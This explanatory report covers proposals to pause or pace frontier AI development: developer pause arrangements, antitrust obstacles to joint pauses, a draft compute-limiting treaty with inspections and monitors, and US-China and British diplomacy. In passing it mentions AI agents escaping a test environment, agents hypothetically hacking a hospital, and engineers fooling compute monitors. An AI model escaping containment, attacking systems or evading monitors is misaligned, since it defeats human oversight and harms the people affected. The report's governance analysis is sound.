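| Mutual auditor | The auditor | A model fails a test | The auditor is satisfied | The pause continues |
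| Anthropic's wait | Anthropic | It trains a model that advances the frontier | 14 days pass | Anthropic can go ahead |
| Amodei's legal wait | Congress and an agency | A company trains a much more capable model | 60 to 90 days pass, unless the agency extends the wait | The company can go ahead unless the agency acts |
| OpenAI's thresholds | Developers, by agreement | A model reaches a capability limit | The developer demonstrates sufficient safeguards | Unspecified |
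| White House accord | Each company and its board | A check finds a fault in its controls | The company fixes the fault | Each company follows its own judgement |

OpenAI's thresholds could be either the strictest of these arrangements or among the weakest, depending on who judges the safeguards. If an independent body had to accept them, a developer would have to stop until it had proved them adequate. If each developer judged its own, the thresholds would be another set of parallel pledges. If every rival had to consent, any one of them could withhold consent to extract concessions, as it could in a joint decision to end a pause.

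According to Diario TI, the two November proposals differ mainly in who decides, since OpenAI relies on an agreement among developers and Amodei relies on the law. OpenAI's reason for wanting shared standards also supports Amodei's approach. OpenAI said it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September at "a real competitive cost", and that it was making important safety decisions without knowing whether other labs had comparable standards. A law with inspectors would give it more assurance than a voluntary agreement that a rival could decline to sign. But Congress might take years to pass such a law, so an agreement is worth trying in the meantime.

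### Whose interests the rules would serve

Some critics think the leading companies want rules that would protect them from competition. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) argues that large firms can absorb compliance costs and influence common standards more easily than newcomers. It also notes that in 2019, when Amodei was OpenAI's research director, the company withheld the full version of GPT-2, a model that now looks primitive. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could stop it.

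The timing of Amodei's essays encouraged suspicion. He published the first before Anthropic sold shares to the public, and some people read it as marketing for the sale. He published the second less than two weeks after the shares began trading on Nasdaq.

The criticism is stronger against some proposals than others. Audits, risk reports and embedded evaluators all require staff and money, which a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can spare more easily than a challenger. OpenAI would also gain influence if everyone adopted a measure that it had spent years tracking. But Anthropic's waiting rule applies to models that advance the frontier, so if Congress wrote the law the same way, the leader would have to wait more often than anyone else. Companies behind the frontier could use their models immediately.

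Anthropic has also accepted a delay, as OpenAI did in September, while at least one rival kept releasing models. Freedom Bunker notes that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Six weeks is a substantial delay when companies are only a few months apart. The delay doesn't prove that Anthropic's motives are pure, since a reputation for safety also attracts customers and staff. Amodei says he relies on this effect, and asks people who join Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down. Self-interest helps coordination if it leads rivals to copy the practice. But companies may copy whatever impresses recruits and neglect the measures that would slow them down.

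### Whether the proposals go far enough

Other critics think the plans would not restrict the most dangerous work. After the September essay, Representative Ro Khanna called for a ban on self-improving AI and for criminal penalties. Representative Ted Lieu welcomed outside evaluators but asked Amodei to certify that Anthropic could turn off its models and agents, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). Representative Greg Casar responded to the November essay by promoting a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to permanently ban superintelligent AI.

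Mowshowitz supports most of Amodei's principles but doubts that they are strong enough. The main developers already test their models before release and let outsiders do some of the testing, so a law requiring tests would change little unless someone could act on a bad result. He also thinks a determined company could satisfy a requirement for risk reports without revealing much. Anthropic itself wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53, California's frontier AI law, and kept a separate policy of its own. Amodei's proposal to let agencies block models partly answers this objection, but the agencies would need enough expertise and independence to use that power.

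The disagreement over a complete pause is harder to settle. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, people would lose its benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would still oppose a pause that included every relevant party. If Amodei would accept one, the obstacle is coordination, which better verification might solve. If he wouldn't, the obstacle is his confidence that developers can make AI safe, which Mowshowitz thinks Amodei has not justified well enough.

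Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. This promise doesn't depend on what rivals do, but only Anthropic can decide when the condition is met. It is also close to the promise the company removed from its policy in February.

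## When competition law lets developers decide together

Anthropic's promise to stop if it can't build AI safely raises no problem under American competition law, because Anthropic made it alone. If Anthropic and its rivals promised one another to stop, they could be breaking the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade".

Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts forbid only unreasonable restraints. They usually apply the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms. But they treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal per se. If a court finds that rivals have agreed to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output, it condemns the agreement without considering their reasons.

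Restricting output is on that list because it tends to raise prices, as price fixing does. Suppose three ferry companies agree that each will cancel a third of its sailings. Seats become scarce and fares rise, even if the companies never discuss fares. Passengers can't avoid the higher fares by switching companies. If only one company had cut its sailings, it would have lost passengers to the other two. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court said judges ordinarily condemn such agreements because "the probability that these practices are anticompetitive is so high". The rule spares courts a long inquiry in every case, though they may occasionally condemn an agreement that did some good.

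A joint pause looks a lot like the ferry agreement, since rivals would agree to stop developing and releasing products. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) argues that a pause may be both the industry's most valuable safety measure and the kind of collaboration most exposed to antitrust law.

Courts make some exceptions to the per se rule. In the NCAA case, the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to a limit on televised college football because sports teams can't offer a contest unless they agree on rules. It still struck down the limit. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) notes that courts may also avoid the per se rule when they have little experience with a type of arrangement. Developers could plausibly argue that judges have no experience with AI pauses, but they would struggle to claim that agreement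 is essential, because companies can sell AI models without agreeing to slow down.

### From separate pauses to a legal duty

Felstead assessed the versions of coordinated pausing that Alaga and Schuett described. The table also includes sharing safety information, which requires less commitment than most of those versions.

| Design | What connects the companies | Risk under the Sherman Act |
|---|---|---|
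| Separate voluntary pauses | Nothing, since each decides alone | Low |
| Sharing safety information | Technical warnings | Low, if they leave out business plans |
| Common auditor | Each must pause if the auditor reports a failure at another | Uncertain |
| Explicit agreement to pause | Promises to one another | High, and possibly illegal per se |
| Pause required by statute | The same legal duty | None from obeying the law |

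Companies face little legal risk if they only watch one another and act alike, as the fishing states did when each cut its catch. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs must allege facts suggesting an actual agreement, not just parallel behaviour. But companies can form an agreement without doing much more. OpenAI's charter promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and to help it. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but helping would presumably need the rival's consent, so Felstead thinks that keeping the second promise could create an agreement to restrict output.

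The obvious model for sharing safety information is a policy statement on cybersecurity that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued in April 2014. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, the agencies said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The statement covered information such as the signature of an attack or a way to block it, and did not extend that assurance to exchanges about prices, customers or strategy. On the same basis, a developer could probably warn its rivals that its agents had found a way out of a test environment. Telling them that it would therefore delay its next model by three months would be riskier, because developers compete partly on release dates.

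With a common auditor, developers sign contracts with the auditor instead of with one another. Felstead thinks a promise to stop because of another developer's failure could still work like a joint limit on output. The developers' best argument for the rule of reason would be that the auditor was independent and applied objective tests that left it no discretion. A federal statute also guarantees the rule of reason to bodies that develop technical standards, and Felstead suggests exploring whether an auditor could qualify as one. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that the statute gives pacing agreements only partial protection.

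### Credible promises and proof of agreement

The notices, checks and penalties that make a promise to pause credible would also help to prove in court that the companies had an agreement. A contract would state who had to stop and when, the notices would show the companies acting on it, and a penalty clause would make it hard for any of them to claim it had decided independently. Felstead calls this "the real quagmire". Linking promises raises suspicion under competition law, while making them separately does not, so the legally safest designs are also among the easiest to abandon.

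Developers can partly avoid this by keeping the checks separate from any promise to slow down. Each company can admit outside evaluators on its own, as Anthropic agreed to do, and Holland & Knight notes that this doesn't require competitors to coordinate. If the evaluators publish what they find, rivals can see whether a company has slowed down and decide for themselves whether to follow. This would resemble the reciprocal steps that Bush and Gorbachev took in 1991. But rivals would have no contract to enforce if a company sped up again. And if evaluators privately passed one company's plans to another, this could help the companies form an illegal agreement.

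How companies describe their cooperation also matters. Holland & Knight thinks a court would view a promise to slow down together very differently from a joint investment in safety research in which each company set its own timetable. The second description would have to be true, though, because rivals that used a research project to settle their release dates would still have agreed on them.

### Whether safety is a defence

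The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to submit competitive bids for work. It argued that price competition would lower the quality of engineering and endanger the public. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Under the rule of reason, courts consider how an agreement affects competition, not whether competition is good for the public, because Congress has already decided that it is. Developers could therefore persuade a court to apply the rule of reason and still be unable to defend their agreement on safety grounds.

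In 1990 the Court also ruled against lawyers in Washington, DC, who refused new court-appointed cases until the city raised their fees, even though better pay might have improved the defence of poor clients.

Felstead replies, cautiously, that frontier AI may be different in kind. Its possible harms are catastrophic and would fall largely on people who had no part in any transaction, so a court might be more lenient towards a monitored pause triggered by a failed test. There is an economic case for this. A client can pay extra for a careful engineer, but people who might die from a virus designed with an AI model usually have no say in which model the virus's maker uses, so competition for customers gives developers little reason to protect them.

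However, bad engineering can also kill people who didn't hire the engineer, such as drivers crossing a bridge, and the Court still rejected the engineers' argument. Developers would have to show that a much larger danger changes the legal rule. A pause after a failed test is narrower than a standing ban on competitive bids, which would help their case.

Even a developer that expected to win might not want to be the test case. Felstead points out that it could face years of litigation, class actions, and state attorneys general who aren't bound by federal decisions about whom to sue. Private plaintiffs who win can recover three times their losses.

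### The lawsuit against four developers

On 18 September 2026, within a week of Amodei's first essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in federal court in northern California. They want to represent other paying subscribers across the country, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*.

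The plaintiffs say the companies reached an illegal agreement largely on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly endorsed Amodei's call to slow down. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal To Slow AI* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs trace the coordination to July, when employees of leading AI companies signed their statement about competitive pressure. They argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable. Their central legal claim, which closely follows the engineers' case, is that the law doesn't let competitors "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous" (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal on AI*).

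The plaintiffs oppose a "shortcut" that "substitutes collective restraint for individual accountability", in words quoted by Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself for safety, or to the companies asking the government for regulation or even an antitrust exemption. They also take the danger seriously. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says AI could "kill us all" if private agreements control its safety.

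The plaintiffs will probably find it hardest to prove an agreement. Altman endorsed pacing, but his only specific commitment was to admit evaluators. A statement complaining of competitive pressure is weak evidence that the companies had arranged to slow down together. Google also went on to release four Gemini 4 models that autumn, but an agreement can be illegal even if one of the parties ignores it. A later plaintiff might have more evidence, such as the standards meetings under the White House accord or OpenAI's proposal for a shared capability limit.

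The case was still a proposed class action when Law360 covered it in late September in *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. No ruling appears to have been reported since.

### What enforcers have said

In his September essay, Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to start work. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by early October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

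Current and former antitrust enforcers from both parties were sceptical. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning companies would use the combination to keep out competitors. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, said existing laws covered dangerous products. Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law could accommodate safety work. He pointed to the 2014 cybersecurity statement as a precedent and offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said legitimate collaboration on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it.

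Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request a ruse and propose a way to structure safety talks in the meantime.

For a company considering a joint pause, these statements are less reassuring than they sound. Mondaq distinguishes the threat reports and joint tests that existing law can accommodate from an agreement about the pace of development. None of the four officials said that rivals may agree to slow down. Kanter also said AI companies "do not need to coordinate" to make safe products, which denies the problem a joint pause is meant to solve. Permission to slow down alone is little help to a developer that fears losing its lead by doing so.

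Developers can still coordinate in useful ways short of a joint pause. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing avenues allow more collective safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

### What guidance could protect

The FTC and the Justice Department had general guidelines on collaboration between competitors from 2000 until they withdrew them in 2024. In February 2026 they asked for comments on new ones, according to Winston & Strawn's *FTC And DOJ Request Public Comments* (2026), and several commenters asked for protection for joint safety work by AI developers. The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In September Woodward said the Justice Department was considering guidance on AI safety, but there is no sign that either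 agency has issued any since October.

Antitrust experts were still asking for guidance on 17 November, in unsigned answers collected in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed an exemption but thought guidance would help. One warned of "a long history" of industries using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another argued that *Professional Engineers* may prevent the agencies from weighing safety against harm to competition at all. On that view, guidance could clarify how developers may share warnings, but it couldn't make a joint pause lawful on safety grounds.

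Developers can describe a specific plan to the Justice Department without waiting for general guidance, and ask whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The department answers in a business review letter. A favourable letter might influence a judge, but it would not prevent states or subscribers from suing. Amodei's waiver would not prevent those suits either if it came from an agency.

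Informal support from officials would offer even less protection. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies that had propped up petrol prices argued that government officials knew about their programme. The Supreme Court held that even tacit approval would not have given them immunity. Trump's signature on the White House accord is therefore unlikely to protect its signatories if their meetings produce an agreement to delay models.

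Congress can provide stronger protection. In 2015 it exempted companies from antitrust law when they share information about cyber threats for cybersecurity purposes. It could write a similarly narrow exemption for pauses that follow a failed safety test, but developers could still refuse to take part. A law requiring every developer to stop at a specified threshold would avoid both the refusals and the antitrust problem, because the companies wouldn't need to agree with one another. Felstead considers such a law the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term. Developers can lawfully campaign for it together, and the subscribers suing them say they don't object to this.

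## Agreements among states to limit frontier AI

A law requiring every American developer to stop at the same threshold would avoid the antitrust problem, but it wouldn't bind developers in China. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, a developer elsewhere would probably catch up within a couple of years.

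Staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, drafted a treaty meant to cover the whole world because they believe companies are on course to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to make it safe. By superintelligence they mean AI substantially smarter than people at every intellectual task.

### A treaty that begins with a ban

The draft limits training runs by how much calculation they use, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP).

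| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No reporting or approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The country reports it beforehand, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model older than the treaty | Banned |

The ban starts below the amount of training computation that leading companies had already used. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴. People could keep using those models. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit computation.

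The treaty would also require any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a facility open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴, so someone with a small private cluster couldn't realistically break the ban. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre. They could also require slow cables between chips, because training a model with 2025 methods requires much faster connections than running one.

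Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside the treaty, so a country that joins can own large clusters in return for accepting the limits. This links a capability to a safety measure, much as the package of K and S does.

Models can still improve under a limit on computation, because researchers keep finding more efficient ways to train them. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a run of 10²² FLOP could produce a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁴ today, and a cluster too small for inspectors to monitor could finish that run in a week.

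The draft treaty therefore bans research that would make training much more efficient, spread it across many small sites, or improve AI chips. To enforce the ban, governments would interview researchers, track where they work, and put auditors inside some organizations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to follow many of them. But they acknowledge that a handful of people using ordinary computers to develop a different kind of AI might escape notice. They also accept that the treaty would sacrifice useful technology, give up the American lead, and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse, though they think racing to superintelligence would be worse in that last respect.

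The draft concentrates on training because, in August 2025, existing models didn't seem able to do much AI research themselves. This is another weakness, and it has grown since then. Once models can do such research, governments also have to control what people use them for, which is harder to monitor. METR's finding that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's progress suggests that a ban on large training runs would now achieve less than it would have in 2025.

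### A council with two vetoes

An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the treaty. It could act only by consensus, and either member could veto decisions by the technical body that runs the inspections. Other countries could recommend amendments but not vote on them. An amendment would take effect for every country as soon as the two council members agreed.

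Scher and colleagues value consensus because it protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them, but consensus also makes the limits hard to tighten. If a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP produces a more capable model every year, an unchanged limit becomes more permissive every year, and a government that wants more powerful AI only has to block any reduction.

The draft partly addresses this by letting the head of the technical body change the limits immediately when waiting would be dangerous. The change lapses after 30 days unless both council members approve it. A tighter limit would therefore be in the same position as S when only S expires, and the government that liked it less could let it lapse. The text is also unclear about whether a member could veto the change within the 30 days.

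The veto does more harm when one member suspects another of cheating. Inspections of suspicious sites need consensus in the council, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own data centres. The draft models these inspections on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council vote to stop it.

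Two other provisions partly make up for this. The technical body has to give the United States and China all its information, and each uses its own intelligence services to check compliance. If a member has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence, the treaty also lets it sabotage or bomb the data centres as a last resort. The council reviews such attacks afterwards, but a council member that carried one out could veto any finding against itself. Copying the chemical weapons rule would be much safer than relying on the threat of air strikes when an inspection is blocked.

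The treaty has no expiry date. A state can leave on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, but during that time it must hand over or disable its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. This is the protection that C needed in the earlier packages, since the capability ends along with the safety measure. It works only if the departing state cooperates, and a state that has decided to race has a strong incentive not to. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters.

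### Building institutions in phases

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) starts from rules that governments were already writing and adds to them over years or decades. He proposes four institutions. National regulators would oversee training at home, and an international agency would harmonise their rules and check that countries followed them. A chip agreement would then deny advanced chips to countries whose rules the agency hadn't certified. Finally, the United States and its allies would carry out the largest training runs in a joint public-private project.

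| Institution | Phases, in order |
|---|---|
| National rules | Risk assessments before the largest runs; stronger security; reports and audits of data centres; power to block a release |
| International agency | Tests of new frontier models; shared testing methods; common safeguards; monitoring; trial inspections |
| Chip agreement | Register of advanced chips; custody records and random audits; security features on chips; enforcement of the agency's safeguards |
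| Joint project | Agreement on a pilot; the pilot; more investment if it goes well; absorption of remaining projects; agreements with adversaries |

For the international agency, each phase supplies something the next one needs. Governments disagree about how dangerous AI is, so their safety institutes first test new models for dangers such as helping people make biological weapons. The institutes then need a secure way to share results, and a common testing method so that the same model doesn't pass in London and fail in Tokyo. With shared evidence, governments can agree on safeguards, such as how well a company must protect a dangerous model from theft. Monitors can then check whether companies meet those standards. They would first check whether companies had published what they promised, then try remote checks that show whether a chip is in use without revealing what it is calculating.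 Inspectors would visit data centres last, to make sure nobody had tampered with the chips.

The national rules also build up in phases. Companies first tell the government about a planned training run and later have to show that its risks are acceptable. They then have to secure the model against theft, and audits have to give the government confidence that nobody is training in secret. A regulator's power to block unsafe models would cover every frontier model in the country only after these steps. Belfield gives no date or threshold for moving to the next phase and expects governments to tighten the rules as models become more dangerous. Governments could therefore stop at an early phase without breaking any promise.

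Belfield's plan has no fixed ceiling on training. Regulators could refuse to approve a particular run, but the agency would promote frontier AI as well as police it, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does with nuclear power. The threshold for extra scrutiny is 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the level at which the draft treaty bans training, and Belfield expects the threshold to rise.

Belfield argues that inspectors from an IAEA for AI could count the resources needed to make AI software, in reply to critics who object that software can't be counted as uranium can. By 2030 the largest training run might need tens of millions of H100 chips or their equivalent and five gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people uses. Many steps in making AI chips are each done by only one to three companies, whereas each item covered by nuclear export controls has between 6 and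 59 manufacturers worldwide. The argument is good as long as the most capable models need enormous data centres. Belfield accepts that much better algorithms, or ways of training a model across many sites, would weaken it.

The main inducement he offers for joining is access to advanced chips, which will matter less to China as it makes more of its own. He can fairly point out that the IAEA also started small. Its first safeguards, in the late 1950s and early 1960s, covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and it now has 178 member states. But that growth took decades, and frontier developers release new models every few months.

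### Monitoring first or limits first

Belfield would build up monitoring before governments impose strict limits. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban large training runs immediately and finish locating chips later. They also describe a slower, six-stage path in an appendix. The United States and China would start with joint declarations, then exchange information about their data centres and give notice of large training runs. They would negotiate the limits and test ways of verifying them in the third stage, and the ban would take effect in the fourth.

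If states set up monitoring before limiting training, everyone can keep training in the meantime, so delay favours the country that expects to gain most from the extra time. This is probably the leader, which could argue about cameras and inspectors' access for years while its companies pulled further ahead. Waiting also makes the eventual limit harder to enforce, because there will be more chips to find and more efficient ways to use them. A ban on training also won't remove a dangerous model that someone trained before the ban took effect.

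A government can end most monitoring by sending inspectors home, but it can't take back the locations of its data centres once a rival knows them. It can reduce this risk by first declaring sites that are already easy to see. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s. Governments could then exchange information about less visible sites in small, equal steps, as A, B and C could have divided K and S into quarters.

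If limits take effect before inspections, delaying the inspections favours any party with hidden chips, because it keeps using them after its rivals have stopped. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, so American officials would worry about this from the start. The country in second place also gains, because a common ceiling stops the leader from using its advantage. Delayed inspections do that country little harm as long as the leader obeys the ceiling.

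Limits are physically easy to reverse if governments keep the chips and use them to run existing models, but this also lets a violator start training quickly. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips, which might force a violator to spend a decade rebuilding, but decided that the benefits of keeping them were worth the shorter warning. The leader would find it easier to agree to a temporary limit, though it couldn't recover the time it lost.

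Limits can work before monitoring is complete if inspectors find the largest clusters fast enough. The table compares how long a cluster of a given size needs for a banned run with how soon Scher and colleagues expect governments to have registered clusters of that size.

| Cluster size, in H100s | Time to perform 10²⁴ FLOP | Expected registration |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Day 1 |
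| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

For all but the largest clusters, registration would come just before a country that started cheating on the first day could finish. Inspectors would need to be inside the largest data centres before the treaty took effect. But the estimates assume that governments search honestly for clusters on their own territory, and a government that hides a cluster won't register it on schedule. The treaty text gives countries 120 days to declare every cluster above the 16-chip limit, and the estimates in the table suggest that is too short.

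Nuclear testing offers an example of each approach. In 1963 governments banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but not underground, because they couldn't reliably detect those. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground tests at 150 kilotons, but the treaty didn't come into force until 1990, after they had agreed on better ways to measure explosions. Both governments said they would respect the cap in the meantime, but American officials suspected the Soviet Union of exceeding it. States can therefore agree to limits without good monitoring, but such limits lead to accusations that nobody can settle.

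The 1963 approach seems better suited to AI. Governments could immediately ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP in data centres with more than 10,000 H100s, which they can already find, and extend the ban to smaller clusters as inspections improve. Scher and colleagues warn that a staged approach gives states more opportunity to hide chips, but a staged ban would still stop the largest runs years sooner than waiting for complete monitoring.

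### Raising the limit and adding a safeguard in one vote

Suppose the draft treaty is in force and some members want to raise the limit from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP. Others want tamper-proof monitors in every large cluster, so that inspectors can tell remotely whether its chips are training a model. Under the treaty, the council can raise the limit only in the same vote that requires the monitors, and the higher limit takes effect only when the technical body certifies that the monitors work.

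If a council member objects, the old limit and the existing inspections continue. Members who want larger models therefore have a reason to accept the monitors. They might try to weaken the requirement to cover most clusters instead of all of them, so the treaty should define the requirement before bargaining over the limit begins. The members could also vote for both the higher limit and the monitors, then disagree about whether the monitors work. Under the draft's normal rules, the United States or China could veto the certificate that the monitors work and so get a second chance to extract concessions. To prevent this, the members would have to give up that veto and let the technical body decide.

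Suppose that a year later engineers discover a way to fool the monitors. The limit should return to 10²⁴ as soon as the technical body confirms the fault, and stay there until that body certifies a repair or every council member agrees otherwise. Developers would have to stop any larger run already in progress. The draft's emergency power wouldn't be enough, because a member that preferred the higher limit could restore it after 30 days by withholding approval.

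Lowering the limit wouldn't remove the models developers had already trained. The members could prepare by requiring developers to keep every model trained under the higher limit in a monitored facility, where inspectors could stop people from using it. The members still couldn't recover stolen copies or undo what developers had learned.

The hardest case is a country outside the treaty that trains a model at 10²⁵ FLOP while the members are still arguing about monitors. Some members will want to raise the limit immediately. The clause forbids this because another country's unsafe model doesn't make the members' own models any safer. The members could first cut off the country's supply of chips and impose sanctions. If this failed, the council could hold an emergency vote on a temporary version of the same package, with inspectors living at each data centre until the monitors were ready.

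If that vote failed too, a frightened member might leave. The draft would require it to give 12 months' notice and surrender chips, which would make leaving almost useless against a rival that had already caught up. Finke's four months' notice would let the member respond sooner, but would also make it easier for any member to threaten to leave. The treaty should at least state which model or data centre outside the treaty would trigger the emergency vote, because a vague promise to consider developments, like NATO's in 1979, would leave members arguing about whether the emergency had begun.

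### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China are far from voting on a training limit, though in 2024 they agreed to keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons. The following year, Xi Jinping proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation that could set rules for AI and might be based in Shanghai. Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* notes that the United States had rejected efforts to regulate AI through international bodies.

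The current dialogue began alongside the trade talks in New York in September 2026. At the Washington summit days later, the leaders agreed on the incident channel, scheduled a separate AI dialogue for November, and extended their trade truce by two months, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, for instance, Washington could tell Beijing that nobody had ordered an attack. But the channel doesn't oblige either country to prevent the break-in. Scher and colleagues place it in the second stage of the path they describe. The United States and China haven't announced the first stage's main promise, never to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals, banks or elections.

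Sharing testing methods would be another modest step. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States work with China on standards for testing whether models could help people make biological weapons. This would give both countries some of the common evidence that Belfield's plan needs, without requiring either to slow down.

Trump flew to Shenzhen on 18 November and met Xi the next day. They promised more cooperation on AI and an action plan for stable relations but announced no major breakthrough, according to the Chinese account in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against the risks of AI and keep it under human control, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports.

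George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, expected the United States and China to make progress more easily on farm trade than on AI or chips. He suggested in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that starting with something easy could build trust. The experiments on bargaining give a reason for caution, because an early deal on soybeans would leave the two governments with less to trade for a later deal on AI.

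Neither government has publicly agreed to limit the size of its training runs, the number of its chips, its AI research, how fast its companies release models, or the use of AI to build better AI. Their understandings about nuclear weapons and other military decisions restrict how armed forces use AI, but not how capable companies can make it.

### Why both governments object to slowing

Trump's main objection is that the United States is ahead. After the September summit he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" and put its lead over China at a year to a year and a half. He told the UN General Assembly that he would resist attempts to rein in AI, and repeated his claim that fears about AI were a hoax, according to The Journal's *Burnham wants UK to lead on developing AI safety* (2026).

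A government that thinks it is winning has a reason to delay limits. But if the US lead over China is closer to ChinaTalk's estimate of six or seven months, Washington has less to protect by waiting than Trump believes, and more reason to want a limit that also holds China back.

Beijing objects partly because of who would be ahead when the slowdown began. It dismissed Amodei's September essay as a Cold War script, and Goldstein and Salib expect it to reject a deal that would keep it permanently in second place. If Chinese policymakers also doubt that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, as Chan reports, they would expect a slowdown to reduce their growth and give them little protection.

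Beijing can therefore support human control of AI without supporting a slower pace. A limit that restricted the United States and China equally and let China buy chips would address China's complaint about being in second place, but the Trump administration is unlikely to offer one while it sees the American lead as an asset. Evidence that AI was close to improving itself without human help might make both governments more willing to accept a limit, though each could also take it as a reason to speed up.

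More than 20 governments, most of them European, called for binding safety measures on advanced AI before the UN meeting in September. China and the United States didn't endorse the call.

### Britain's proposed compact

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has offered to act as an "honest broker". On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement, and that countries must agree that humans will always keep control of it. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the government proposes a "Manchester Compact" among the G20, the group of major economies that Britain will lead in 2027. It would have four parts:

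- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The compact would not cap training, so it is closer to the early phases of Belfield's plan than to the draft treaty. Britain has also offered other countries help from its AI Security Institute, which could provide the shared testing methods that an international agency would need. The institute has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart, which receives around $10 million a year, according to *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (Associated Press, 2026).

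Burnham wants leaders to sign the compact at their summit in November 2027. He has also said waiting until then would be too slow, as *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports. His government promised that the institute would publish proposed international standards before the G20 met in Miami in December 2026, so companies and governments could start using them before anyone signs the compact.

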